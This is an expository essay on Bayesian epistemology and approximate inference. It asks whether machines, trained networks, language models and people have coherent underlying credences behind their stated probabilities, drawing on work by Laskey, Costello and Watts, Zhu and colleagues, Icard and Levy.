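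The result depends on the machine's starting numbers. It calculates a number for valve 1 from its current number for valve 2, then a new number for valve 2 from that, and so on. If it starts with 0.6 for valve 2, it gets 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and eventually 0.83. If it starts with 0.4, the numbers fall to 0.17. If it updates both numbers at once, starting from 0.3 for one valve and 0.7 for the other, its number for valve 1 ends up alternating between 0.83 and 0.17.

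Averaging over many starts doesn't recover the model's probability either, except by luck. Suppose the valves agree on 99.85 per cent of days and the model gives valve 1 a 0.90 probability of failing. If the machine picks its starting number uniformly at random between 0 and 1, it ends up near 1 about 64 per cent of the time and near 0 otherwise, so the average is roughly 0.64 instead of 0.90.

Suppose a second machine has a model that assigns probability 1 to both valves failing. Asked for the probability that valve 1 fails, it answers 1, as its model implies. In the first machine's model, the valves always agree and the probability is ½, but that machine may also answer 1. An observer who hears only this answer can't tell which model produced it, but further questions would help. If both machines learn that valve 1 works, the first will conclude that valve 2 works too, while the second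 will have no answer, because its model gave this evidence probability 0.

The first machine can't detect the problem from how well its own search went. *Approximate inference*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, explains that a machine can't minimise the divergence directly, because the formula contains the probabilities it is trying to find. It minimises a related quantity called free energy instead. Suppose the model stores a weight for each outcome, and an outcome's probability is its weight divided by the total weight *Z*. Then

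D = F + log *Z*,

where the free energy F is the same sum as D but with weights in place of the model's probabilities. For 100 valves *Z* is a sum of 2^100 weights, so the machine may be unable to compute it. But *Z* stays the same throughout the search, so whatever lowers F lowers D by the same amount. The machine can therefore tell that one approximation is better than another without knowing how good either is. Suppose the first machine gives weight 1 to "both fail" and to "both work", while the second gives weight 1 to "both fail" and 0 to everything else. When they answer that both valves fail, both have a free energy of 0. But *Z* is 2 for the first machine and 1 for the second, so the divergence is 1 bit for the first and 0 for the second.

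The machine may not even find the best approximation of this kind. *Fast Convergence of Belief Propagation to Global Optima* (2019) notes that finding it, or one close to it, is NP-hard in general.

### Searching through models

An agent may also be unable to compute its underlying belief because it has too many models to consult at once. Laskey (1992), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, studied an agent that forecasts a series of events and learns after each forecast whether the event happened. The agent has a finite set of models, each a recipe for making forecasts. Ideally, it would give each model a weight and use the weighted average of their forecasts. After each event, it would multiply each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Laskey calls the resulting mixture the agent's larger-world model. The agent can consult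 only two models at a time, so it has to approximate this mixture.

1. Make a forecast with the current model.
2. Pick an alternative model at random.
3. For each of the two, multiply the model's initial weight by the probability it gives to everything observed so far. Keep the model with the higher result.

Suppose the valve machine has two models of valve 7, one with a failure probability of 0.01 a day and one with 0.05, and starts with equal weights. If the valve fails three times in 100 days, the weights become about 0.30 and 0.70, and the mixture forecasts 0.038 for the next day. An agent that uses only the model with the higher weight forecasts 0.05. After 1,000 days with 50 failures, the weight of the first model is about 10^−18, and the two forecasts are practically the same. A machine could easily compute this mixture, but with billions of models it would have to rely on the search.

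Laskey proved that the search works in the long run if one of the models is correct and the search visits every model infinitely often, even if it visits the correct one very rarely. Under these conditions, the probability that the current model assigns to what happens, divided by the probability that the correct model assigns to it, approaches 1 with probability 1. So if the mixture describes the agent's expectations, the agent should expect its forecasts to become very close to the mixture's.

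The agent can't tell at any given time how closely it has approximated the larger-world model. Laskey therefore says that it does not "know" its larger-world beliefs, which suggests that it has such beliefs but can't access them. But earlier in the paper, Laskey refuses to call the larger-world model the agent's true beliefs, or even to assume that the agent has beliefs about the larger world. Laskey assumes only that the agent would prefer the larger-world model if it could compute it.

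I think this caution is right. You may prefer a meteorologist's forecast to your own without having heard it, but that doesn't mean you already believe it. In Laskey's second interpretation of the mathematics, the models belong to other agents, whom the forecaster interviews one at a time as possible advisers. The mixture is then an average of these agents' opinions, which the forecaster has never collected. The theorem still holds, so it can't show that the mixture is what the forecaster believes.

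Convergence also requires a perfect memory, because the agent must test each new model against the whole record. Laskey therefore considers a forgetful agent that compares two models only on the data from a trial period. Suppose valve 7 fails with probability 0.05. In 60 per cent of ten-day trials the valve doesn't fail, and the agent then prefers the model with 0.01. With 100-day trials, the agent makes this mistake 12 per cent of the time. Longer trials help, but at any fixed length the agent keeps returning to bad models from time to time, and its forecasts don't converge to the mixture's.

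### Dividing an answer between belief and error

An observer who sees only an agent's answers has to decide how much of each answer to attribute to the model and how much to the procedure. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied the same problem for preferences in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's rationality and mistakes. The observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation and tries to infer its reward function.

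Any behaviour is consistent with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp that drowns in a sugar-water trap. The wasp may want sugar and plan badly, or it may want to drown and plan well.

The simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour need not be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that specifies both the planner and the reward function. They showed that in any reasonable programming language, some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. In one, the agent wants nothing and simply behaves as it does, and in another, it plans perfectly and is rewarded for doing exactly what it does. An explanation that people would find sensible has to include details of human error, such as why irrelevant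 numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that these details make the explanation longer. They do prove that any explanation has a counterpart of similar length in which the agent wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what it wants. To rule such explanations out, the observer needs what they call normative assumptions about rewards or planners, which observing behaviour cannot supply.

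Much of this carries over to beliefs, with a model in place of the reward function and an inference procedure in place of the planner. Any model fits any set of answers if the procedure ignores the model and reads the answers from a table. The reversal also works if we swap "fails" and "works" throughout the valve machine's model and add an instruction to swap them back before answering. The machine then gives the same answers, though its model now implies that the most reliable valves are the most likely to fail.

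However, the explanation with perfect planning doesn't always carry over from rewards to beliefs. Any fixed behaviour is ideal for some reward function, but incoherent answers don't follow exactly from any probability model. If a machine answers 0.10 and 0.15 for two descriptions of the same event, an observer knows that it isn't computing both answers exactly from one model. The observer can then tell that there is an error, but not what the machine believes. An observer can also check a model against the evidence the machine has seen, and this check has no obvious counterpart for rewards. If the machine has seen thousands of records of valves failing, it would be strange for it to have concluded that they hardly ever fail. But this assumes that the machine learns sensibly, which is least safe to assume about an agent that makes systematic errors.

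*The Bayesian brain*, another chapter of the same textbook, contains a less contrived example. Suppose an agent incurs a penalty that depends on how far its evidence moves its beliefs. The best compromise between accuracy and the penalty is to apply Bayes' rule, but with the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis raised to the power 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the weight given to the penalty.

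Consider two valve machines, each of which begins with a credence of ½ that valve 1 has failed.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if the valve has failed | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Chance of an alarm if the valve works | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Procedure | costly inference with λ = 1 | exact inference |
| What the model implies after an alarm | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Answer after an alarm | 0.75 | 0.75 |

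For machine A, an alarm is nine times as likely if the valve has failed, but with λ = 1 it uses the square root of this ratio, which gives odds of three to one, or a credence of 0.75. The machines continue to agree after any series of independent alarms and silences. Asking them how often a failed valve sets off the alarm could distinguish them, but only if they read the answer directly from their models.

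Economists face a related problem when they try to infer both what people want and what they expect. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone doesn't determine both, but that an observer can sometimes recover beliefs by taking the rewards as known. For example, if we assume that professional tennis players want to win, their choices of where to serve can reveal how they think each kind of serve affects their chances. This still requires an assumption about how players turn their beliefs into serves. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it is practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture the true relation between people's preferences and behaviour.

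### Paying for accurate reports

Perhaps an agent would reveal its underlying belief if we paid it to be accurate. A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which an agent does best, by its own expectations, if it reports its actual credence. For example, suppose an agent reports a probability *r* that valve 1 will fail, and we charge it (1 − *r*)² dollars if the valve fails and *r*² dollars if it doesn't. If its credence is *c*, the charge it expects is

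*c* × (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *c*) × *r*² = *c* × (1 − *c*) + (*r* − *c*)².

This is lowest when *r* equals *c*. Laskey mentions the logarithmic rule, under which the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If none of the models is correct, an agent that searches as described above tends to settle on the model with the best average score under this rule.

A scoring rule gives an agent a reason to report honestly, but it doesn't help the agent do the inference. For the machine that is certain both valves fail, the expected charge under its own model is 50 cents for reporting 1 and 25 cents for reporting ½. But if the machine calculates the expected charge with its approximation, it expects to pay nothing for reporting 1, so it sees no reason to change its report.

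After enough losses the machine might learn to report something else. But the charges depend on what the valves do. If valve 1 fails on 90 per cent of days, the charges will push the report towards 0.9, even though the model implies ½. We could instead base the charges on days simulated from the model, to elicit the number that the model implies. But anyone who can simulate those days can estimate the number by counting, and neither method works when the evidence is very unlikely.

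### More time, or a margin of error

If we instead define an agent's belief as the answer it would approach with unlimited time, the belief depends on the agent's procedure as well as its model. Suppose again that the valves agree with probability 0.92. If a machine uses the mean-field approximation, its answer stays at 0.83 or 0.17 however long it runs. Another machine with the same model might use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws the state of one valve at random given the current state of the other. This machine reports how often valve 1 was in the failed state, and its answer approaches ½.

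Even Gibbs sampling can be slow. If the valves agree with probability 0.999, about one redraw in a thousand changes a valve's state, so the machine may need many thousands of redraws before its answer is near ½. If the valves always agree, a machine that starts with both valves failed will always redraw them as failed, and its limit is 1.

If we count only procedures whose limit is the probability that the model implies, the limit is just the underlying belief again, and appealing to unlimited time doesn't help anyone find it. *Some issues with Bayesian epistemology* adds that waiting for a sampling method to converge can be as hard as the original problem. If the machine stops the sampler early, its answers vary between runs and often resemble well-known fallacies.

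Bounding the error is more promising. *Mean-field approximation, convex hierarchies, and the optimality of correlation rounding* (2018) describes two ways of estimating log *Z*. The mean-field approximation searches only among independent distributions, and its estimate is never too high. Convex relaxations search a set that is larger than the set of real distributions but easier to handle, and their estimate is never too low. The gap between the two estimates is therefore at least as large as D, the divergence of the mean-field answer from the model. With natural logarithms, Pinsker's inequality implies that the approximation's probability for any event is off by at most the square root of D/2. A gap of 0.02 guarantees that every probability is within 0.1 of the one the model implies.

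For the two valves that always agree, D is about 0.69 in these units, so the error is at most 0.59. A machine with this bound could report that its underlying belief about valve 1 is between 0.41 and 1, which is correct but not very informative. For 50 such independent pairs, the divergences add up to about 35 and the error bound exceeds 1, which rules nothing out. Dagum and Luby's theorem implies that we can't expect any fast method to give useful bounds for every network.

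A narrow bound, when available, is a good enough reply to the inaccessibility argument. A machine that can place its underlying belief between 0.60 and 0.62 has identified that belief at least as precisely as a person who says they are about 60 per cent sure.

### Looking inside the machine

If an agent stores its model separately from its procedure, someone else may be able to find out what it believes. An engineer could copy machine A's model, which contains the numbers 0.9 and 0.1, and apply Bayes' rule to get 0.9. For a harder problem, the engineer could use a bigger computer to work out an underlying belief that the machine can't access. If exact inference is too hard for any computer that people could build, nobody can find out exactly what the model implies, even though anyone can read it.

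An agent's model can be built into its structure rather than stored as a list in memory. *Approximate inference* describes a hypothetical circuit of neurons that looks for contours in an image. Connections between neurons for neighbouring places encode the assumption that contours are smooth, and the neurons' random firing draws samples from the probabilities that the model implies. Without the randomness, a similar circuit would move towards the single most probable contour. Someone who knew how the circuit worked could read its assumptions from the wiring and attribute the rest of its behaviour to the inference procedure.

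This fails for some trained neural networks. Suppose engineers write a simulator in which alarms are as reliable as in machine A's model. They simulate a million days and train a network to estimate from the alarms whether valve 1 has failed. Then they delete the simulator. This method is called amortised inference, because the engineers do most of the computation once, during training, and reuse the result for every later question. The network computes an answer directly from the alarms, usually somewhat less accurately than an approximation worked out separately for each case.

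Suppose the trained network outputs 0.75 after an alarm. It might have learned the right model and be underreacting to the evidence, like machine A, or it might have learned the wrong model and be using it correctly, like machine B. We could tell those two machines apart by checking whether 0.9 or 0.75 was stored in memory. But the network has only a large set of weights that turn alarms into outputs, and perhaps no part of it represents how reliable alarms are.

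If we treat the simulator that trained the network as its model, its underlying belief is 0.9, but identical networks could then have different underlying beliefs about the valve. Another team might train a network perfectly on a simulator with machine B's numbers and end up with exactly the same weights, so the two networks would give the same answer to every question. Some philosophers accept that an agent's history can affect what it believes, but it still seems wrong to credit the first network with a credence of 0.9 when nothing in it corresponds to that number. The engineers can call 0.75 an error because they know what the simulator implied, but many networks learn from records of real events instead, so there may never have been an explicit model to compare them with.

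Training might still produce a separate model inside a network. In the comments on *How we picture Bayesian agents*, one person suggests that a network may do a small inference step for each question, using abstractions it learned in training. Another doubts that this holds beyond toy cases, and suspects that the evidence comes from a small, simplified network trained on linear regression, which differs from large language models in too many ways. Researchers could test the idea on the valve network by looking for a part that seems to represent the reliability of alarms, altering it, and checking whether all the answers that depend on reliability change as Bayes' rule requires. If the answers do change that way, it would be reasonable to call that part the model. Otherwise, there may be no underlying belief for the network's answers to approximate.

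### Is such an agent irrational?

An agent can have a coherent model and still give incoherent answers. Suppose the valve machine simulates a few hundred days and estimates a probability of 0.61 that water reaches the town. It then runs a separate simulation and estimates a probability of 0.41 that the water doesn't. If the machine trades at these prices, someone can sell it both tickets for $1.02, and it will get back $1. Its coherent model doesn't prevent this loss, because de Finetti's argument is about the prices at which an agent trades.

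The machine could have avoided this loss by running one simulation and subtracting the result from 1. It is fair to criticise it for not doing so, because the remedy takes almost no extra computation. But finding every incoherence in a long list of credences is NP-hard, so it would be unreasonable to call the machine irrational for failing at that.

Coherent answers can also be worse than incoherent ones. The mean-field machine that is certain both valves fail has coherent answers. But it will pay up to a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if valve 1 fails, although by its own model the ticket is worth 50 cents. A machine that used simulation might answer 0.50 for "valve 1 fails" and 0.51 for "valve 1 works". These answers are incoherent, but each is within 0.01 of the model's probability.

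Machine A answers 0.75 where its model implies 0.9, so it violates Bayes' rule. But given how much computation it needs to change its beliefs, no other policy would serve it better. If we judge an agent by what it has the resources to compute, machine A is rational. *Some issues with Bayesian epistemology* objects that we can't rescue the Bayesian ideal simply by including computation in the decision problem, since working out how much computation is needed takes computation too, and so does deciding whether to work that out. This shows that an agent can't calculate the best use of its time from scratch, but machine A doesn't need to, because its designers could have chosen its procedure.

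Machine B gives the same answers as machine A and follows Bayes' rule perfectly. So we can't tell whether an agent is misusing its model without knowing what the model is. If a trained network that answers 0.75 has no separate model, we can still ask whether its answers are accurate and coherent, but not whether they match what it really believes.

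## Do people's answers reveal probabilities behind them?

An engineer could copy a model out of machine A's memory, but nobody can do that with a person, so psychologists have to work from what people say. People's answers break the laws of probability, but the errors follow patterns, and two theories explain many of them by supposing that each person has coherent probabilities and reports them imperfectly.

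### Answers that don't add up

In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People make this error, called the conjunction fallacy, even without a character sketch. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

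People also tend to give an event a higher total probability when they judge the different ways it could happen separately. In a 1994 study by Tversky and Derek Koehler, students estimated on average that a random death in the United States had a 58 per cent chance of being from natural causes. Students who judged the natural causes separately gave 22 per cent to heart disease, 18 per cent to cancer and 33 per cent to other natural causes, for a total of 73 per cent.

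Listing examples of an event in a question can raise or lower people's estimates of its probability. In 2017, Ishita Dasgupta, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman told people that a scene contained an object such as a table, and asked how likely the scene was to contain another object whose name began with a given letter. Estimates rose when the question listed a few likely objects as examples and fell when it listed unlikely ones, even though the event was the same.

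One person's answers also vary. Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* describes experiments in which people answered a question differently when it was repeated after many others, and did not notice. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to estimate quantities, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then asked them again. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than a single guess, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. We would expect this if each guess is a random draw from a distribution that contains more knowledge than any single guess.

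### Probability theory plus noise

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, add one simple fault to an otherwise perfect reasoner. The reasoner's memory holds a number of episodes, and each episode has a flag for each type of event, set to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. To judge how probable rain is, the reasoner counts the episodes flagged for rain and divides by the total. But it misreads each flag with a small probability *d*. If *p* is the proportion it would find without misreading any flags, its average answer is

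(1 − *d*) × *p* + *d* × (1 − *p*) = (1 − 2*d*) × *p* + *d*.

The misreadings don't balance out, because a rare event has far more 0s to misread than 1s. With *d* = 0.1, an event with *p* = 0.02 gets an average answer of 0.116, and its opposite gets 0.884. Psychologists have long known that people avoid extreme probabilities in this way, and call it conservatism. The two averages still add up to 1, as people's answers about an event and its opposite generally do.

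The model also explains why estimates rise when people judge cases separately. Each question adds its own *d*, so if an event divides into *n* cases, the answers about the cases add up to (*n* − 1) × *d* more than the answer about the whole. For natural deaths, the excess was 0.15 with three cases, which gives *d* = 0.075 and an error-free probability of about 0.59 for natural causes. But one excess can't test the model, since we can always choose *d* to fit it.

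Better tests use sums in which the noise should cancel. The laws of probability imply that

P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*) − P(*A* or *B*) = 0.

Each of the four average answers contains one *d*, and two of the answers are subtracted, so the sum should still be zero even though all four are biased. Other sums, such as P(*A* and *B*) + P(*A* and not *B*) − P(*A*), have one *d* left over, so they should all equal *d* instead of zero. Costello and Watts found both patterns in two experiments. If people used rules of thumb unrelated to probability, it would be a strange coincidence for the errors in four separate judgments to cancel. In *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, Costello, Watts and Fisher (2018) compared the noise model with a rival based on the mathematics of quantum theory in four more experiments, and the noise model matched people's answers better.

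The conjunction fallacy is harder to explain. If *d* is the same for every question, the average answer for a conjunction can't exceed the average for either part. Random errors would sometimes reverse the order of a person's answers, but not for 85 per cent of people. Costello and Watts later suggested that people misread conjunctions more often. Suppose someone's error-free probabilities are 0.05 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.045 that she is a feminist bank teller. If *d* is 0.1 for the single event and 0.15 for the conjunction, the average answers are 0.14 and 0.18, so the conjunction gets the higher one.

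In *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, Crupi and Tentori (2016) doubt that noise explains the conjunction fallacy, and point out that even if it did, people's judgments would still be systematically biased. In an experiment they published with Selena Russo in 2013, participants read about someone with a degree in violin performance. Participants thought this person more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, yet tended to judge "an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons" more probable than "an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella". Pulling every probability towards ½ can't produce this reversal. Costello and Watts replied that their model can match it with suitable settings, because it treats conditional probabilities in a more complicated way.

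### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, get the same averages without any misreading. In their theory, people have a model of the subject, perhaps an unconscious one, and draw samples from it by remembering or imagining cases. The valve machine could simulate 18,445 days, but someone at a fair who wonders whether they can knock down a coconut may imagine only one or two throws. Two imagined hits are a poor reason to be certain of hitting. People therefore moderate the count with a prior, an assumption about how common different probabilities are. In effect, they add *b* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures to their *N* samples. If *S* of the samples are successes, they answer

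(*S* + *b*)/(*N* + 2*b*),

which on average is (*Np* + *b*)/(*N* + 2*b*), where *p* is the probability that their model implies.

Suppose *p* = 0.7, *N* = 2 and *b* = 1. The person answers 0.75 after two successes, 0.5 after one and 0.25 after none. These results have probabilities 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09, so the average answer is 0.60, and the person never answers 0.7.

This adjustment can make answers more accurate. With two samples and *p* = 0.7, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from 0.32 for the raw proportion to 0.19. But for very rare events the error increases, from 0.07 to 0.25 when *p* = 0.01. So the adjustment is worthwhile only if the prior roughly fits the probabilities people encounter.

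The adjustment also makes answers incoherent. Suppose someone imagines a single throw, which hits the coconut and knocks it off. With *b* = 1, they give ⅔ to a hit, ⅔ to a hit that knocks the coconut off, and ⅓ to a hit that doesn't. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1. Zhu and colleagues think this does people little harm, because people would imagine different throws for each question anyway, so even raw proportions would rarely be coherent.

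### Icy, frosty, normal and typical

The sampler's average answer equals the noise model's if *d* = *b*/(*N* + 2*b*), which is ¼ in the example above. Sums that involve only single events, conjunctions and disjunctions therefore cancel in one theory if they cancel in the other.

The theories differ over conditional probabilities. To judge how likely ice is on a frosty day, the noisy reasoner searches its memory for frosty days and may misread both the frost flags and the ice flags. The sampler imagines only frosty days and adjusts the count as usual. Consider the sum

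P(icy | frosty) × P(frosty) + P(icy | not frosty) × P(not frosty) − P(icy).

This sum is zero under the laws of probability, and also under the noise model if we put in its average answers. Under the sampler, it is positive for rare events that tend to occur together. For example, suppose one day in ten is frosty, and ice forms on 80 per cent of frosty days and 5 per cent of other days. With *d* = 0.1, the sampler gives a sum of about 0.05.

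Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about the weather on a random day in England. Each person answered 20 questions about "icy" and "frosty" and 20 about "normal" and "typical", answering each question three times. The researchers calculated four sums of this type for each pair. Seven of the eight differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicts, which is above zero for the rare pair and below zero for the common one. In another experiment, 84 people judged less closely related pairs, such as "cold" and "rainy". These sums were close to zero, which fits both theories.

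The sampler best fit the average answers of 40 of the 59 people and 52 of the 84. But when Zhu and colleagues fitted the whole spread of each person's answers, the sampler did better only if they allowed at most 17 samples. With more, the noise model did as well or better. They also note that the two models would agree on every average if the noise model treated conditional probabilities the way the sampler does.

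The theories also differ in how much answers should vary. Suppose an event has *p* = 0. A sampler with *N* = 2 and *b* = 1 always answers 0.25. Someone who reads two memories with *d* = ¼ also answers 0.25 on average, but says 0 about 56 per cent of the time, ½ about 38 per cent and 1 about 6 per cent. According to *Investigating the symmetry of human probability judgment biases*, Sundh, Zhu, Chater and Sanborn compared the theories using the relation between averages and variability, and found evidence for a prior.

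### Working backwards to the probability

If either theory is right, we can in principle recover *p* from a person's average answer *r*:

*p* = (*r* − *d*)/(1 − 2*d*).

An average answer of 0.60 is compatible with *p* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.25, with *p* = 0.625 and *d* = 0.1, and with *p* = 0.6 and no distortion. But we can find *d* from the sums in which everything except one *d* cancels. The theories use the same formula for single events, so we don't need to know which theory is right to work out *p*.

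This requires *d* to be the same for every question in the sum, and both theories allow it to be larger for conjunctions. Zhu and colleagues could not observe *p* independently, so they treated the underlying probabilities as unknowns, three for each pair of weather words, and looked for the values that best fitted the answers. They assumed coherence by considering only coherent values. The good fit supports that assumption, but a different theory of the distortion could give different values.

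Even if we knew the theory was true, our estimate of *p* for one person and one event would be poor. For the sampler with *N* = 2, *b* = 1 and *p* = 0.7, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.19 after three answers. Reducing this to 0.05 would take about 42 independent answers, but people tend to remember what they said before, so their repeated answers are unlikely to be independent.

We also need a reason to count *p*, rather than the answer, as the person's credence. Zynda showed that an agent's choices fit the numbers 9*P* + 1 as well as they fit *P*, if we change the decision rule to match. The average answers here are a similar rescaling, (1 − 2*d*)*P* + *d*. If people also bet at these moderated numbers, de Finetti would say that those are their credences.

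The best reason to prefer *p* is that it helps to cause the answers. In the sampler, *p* determines how often each kind of case comes to mind, and the answer approaches *p* as the person takes more samples. This argument depends on people actually sampling, and there is some evidence that they do from experiments in which one of two responses is correct on, say, 70 per cent of trials. The best strategy is to choose that response every time, but many people choose it only about 70 per cent of the time, as they would if they imagined one case and chose the response that was correct in it. They choose it more often when the reward is larger. Taking more samples would explain this, since the majority of five samples favours the better response 84 per cent of the time.

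### The same tests on language models

In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths used these sums to test GPT-4 and other language models of the time. The models' judgments were often incoherent and deviated systematically, in ways similar to people's. When a model judged the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for middling probabilities, as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths suggested that something like the Bayesian sampler could explain both results. The best current models are far more capable than those tested, so the results may not apply to them.

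Researchers can also look for probabilities inside a language model. In 2025, Zhu, Haijiang Yan and Griffiths trained a second network on open models' internal representations of events and their opposites, with a constraint that the extracted probabilities for each pair should add up to 1. The extracted numbers were more coherent than the ones the models stated, and were close to the true probabilities. The method imposes the coherence, but the accuracy suggests that the representations contain information that the models don't fully use in their stated answers. Before calling an extracted number the model's credence, though, we would want to know whether changing the part of the representation it came from changes what the model says or does.

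### Samples without probabilities

Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater argued in *Bayesian Brains without Probabilities* (2016) that the brain draws samples but neither represents probabilities nor calculates with them. Someone who wonders about rain can bring rainy and dry days to mind, but nothing in their brain stands for a 0.7 probability of rain. Sanborn and Chater also helped develop the Bayesian sampler. The two ideas are compatible because the sampler uses *p* to predict people's answers, while people have access only to their samples.

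Icard proposes that a credence is a propensity to sample. A person's credence in an event is, roughly, the proportion of times their internal model would produce the event if it ran repeatedly. A roulette wheel has a 1/38 chance of landing on 7, even though no part of the wheel represents that probability. Similarly, a person could have a credence of 0.7 without storing that number or being able to report it.

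His main example is a small network that generates rooms. It has five switches, for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink, and a weight for each of the ten pairs, which is positive if the two objects tend to go together. The network repeatedly picks a switch at random, adds up the weights between it and the switches that are on, and turns it on with probability

1/(1 + *e*^(−total)),

or otherwise turns it off. If the total is 1.1, the probability is 0.75. This is a form of Gibbs sampling, and after enough steps the pattern of switches is a sample room. The ten weights imply a probability for each of the 32 possible rooms, and therefore for every event about them. If we hold the window and lamp switches on, the network produces a chair 81 per cent of the time. If we hold the stove and sink on instead, it produces one 24 per cent of the time.

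Propensities obey the laws of probability automatically, so on this view the credences that come from one model can't be incoherent. But a person can still misuse them. Someone who searches memory for words ending in "ing", and separately for words with "n" in the sixth place, will find the first search easier and may give those words the higher number. Icard would say that this person used the wrong method to compare the two, and that their degrees of belief don't conflict.

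But the starting point affects the network's output until it has run for many steps, and people may take only a few. Suppose that at each step a person keeps imagining the same scene with probability 0.9 and otherwise imagines a new one, and that 30 per cent of new scenes contain the event. After five steps, the chance of imagining the event is 71 per cent if the first scene contained it and 12 per cent if it didn't. This would explain why mentioning likely or unlikely objects changes people's estimates, since the objects mentioned determine which scene they imagine first.

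So it matters which propensity we choose. The propensity of the short process people actually run depends on the question's wording, so a person could have several credences in one event. The long-run propensity of 0.30 doesn't depend on the wording, but the person may never run the process long enough to get near it. The long-run propensity seems the better candidate for what the person's model implies, though the short-run one seems to predict their answers better.

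Sampling can also favour some outcomes for practical reasons. Falk Lieder and colleagues suggest that people imagine extreme outcomes more often than they expect them to happen, so as not to overlook them. They estimate that someone deciding whether to text while driving would otherwise need 700 million samples for an even chance of imagining a disaster. A hiker who sees a snake may think of a poisonous bite at once, while agreeing that few local snakes are poisonous. Icard is inclined to say that the bite really is probable for the mind's unconscious purposes. But he admits that someone who keeps imagining the snake reciting Shakespeare probably won't act on it, and that it is hard to say which imaginings count as samples. The hiker seems to have one number that controls flinching and another that controls what they would bet, like the valve machine whose scheduler and alarm use different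 tables.

### Events that have never come up

Taken literally, the noise model requires a flag for every type of event in every remembered episode, which is impossible for the same reason that a full table of credences is. We could instead suppose that people work out from the details of an episode whether the event happened. Then *p* has a definite value before anyone asks, at least if the memories are detailed enough. But *p* is 0 for any event the person has never experienced. Someone who has seen neither a zebra in an overcoat nor a flood in their own street would give the same average answer, *d*, for both.

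The Bayesian sampler avoids this, because people can imagine things they have never seen. If a person's model would produce a flood in one case out of 50, that is true whether or not they have ever thought about floods. But when they can't imagine any relevant cases, *N* is 0 and the formula gives *b*/2*b* = ½, whatever *p* is. So an answer of "50 per cent" may mean that someone considers the event as likely as not, or that they couldn't imagine any relevant cases.

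Icard's proposal likewise gives people credences in events they have never considered, but only where they have a model that can generate those events. He is confident that P and NP are different because of expert opinion and the mathematical evidence, not because he imagines more cases in which they differ than in which they are the same. Even when people can generate an answer, their propensity to give it may not be a credence. People asked for a random digit tend to favour 7, but that doesn't mean they expect more sevens among the distant digits of π.

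If there are only samples behind people's answers, and we don't count the tendency to produce those samples as a belief, then a person has no credence in a new event until some cases come to mind, and forms any belief about it on demand.

### Does approximating Bayes make people rational?

In *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, Levy (2023) argues that they can't, even if they describe people perfectly. His main example is how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. In 2013, Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a model in which people run a rough physical simulation of the tower, with some uncertainty about where the blocks are. They estimated that people run it only three to seven times. Bayesian epistemology requires credences that follow Bayes' rule exactly, and so few simulations don't produce them.

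The difference shows up in people's mistakes. In a later experiment, people judged some combinations of physical events more probable than one of the events alone. Defenders of the simulation model suggested that people save effort by simulating only some of the objects. Levy accepts that this may explain the fallacy, but it doesn't make the judgment rational.

One reply is that people are approximately Bayesian. Levy answers that we usually call something an approximation because someone is deliberately using an easier substitute for the exact solution, or because the result comes close to it. A physicist who runs a simulation millions of times meets both conditions, while a person who imagines a tower a few times generally meets neither. Levy is partly right. If the true probability that the tower falls is 0.7, the proportion of falls in five simulations will typically be off by about 0.20,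 which makes it a poor estimate. But if the person only has to say whether the tower will fall, going with the majority gives the more probable answer 84 per cent of the time. So a few simulations may be fairly good for making a decision even when they approximate a credence badly.

Levy also says that, except perhaps in rare cases, the mind doesn't approximate anything and simply works as it does. This goes too far if the sampling theories are right. In that case, a person's own model implies a probability, and their answers would get closer to it with more samples, so the answers have something to approximate. The answers may still be too far from that probability to count as rational by Bayesian standards.

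Another reply is to change the standard and call people rational if they make the best use of limited time and computing power. Levy objects that this is a standard for achieving goals, whereas the original question was what to believe given the evidence. He thinks we still need the stricter standard, for example to judge scientific reasoning. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, openly adopts the goal-based standard. Under it, a way of proceeding is rational if it is the best the agent can do, given the agent's limits and what counts as things going well for it. A person can meet this standard and still be incoherent.

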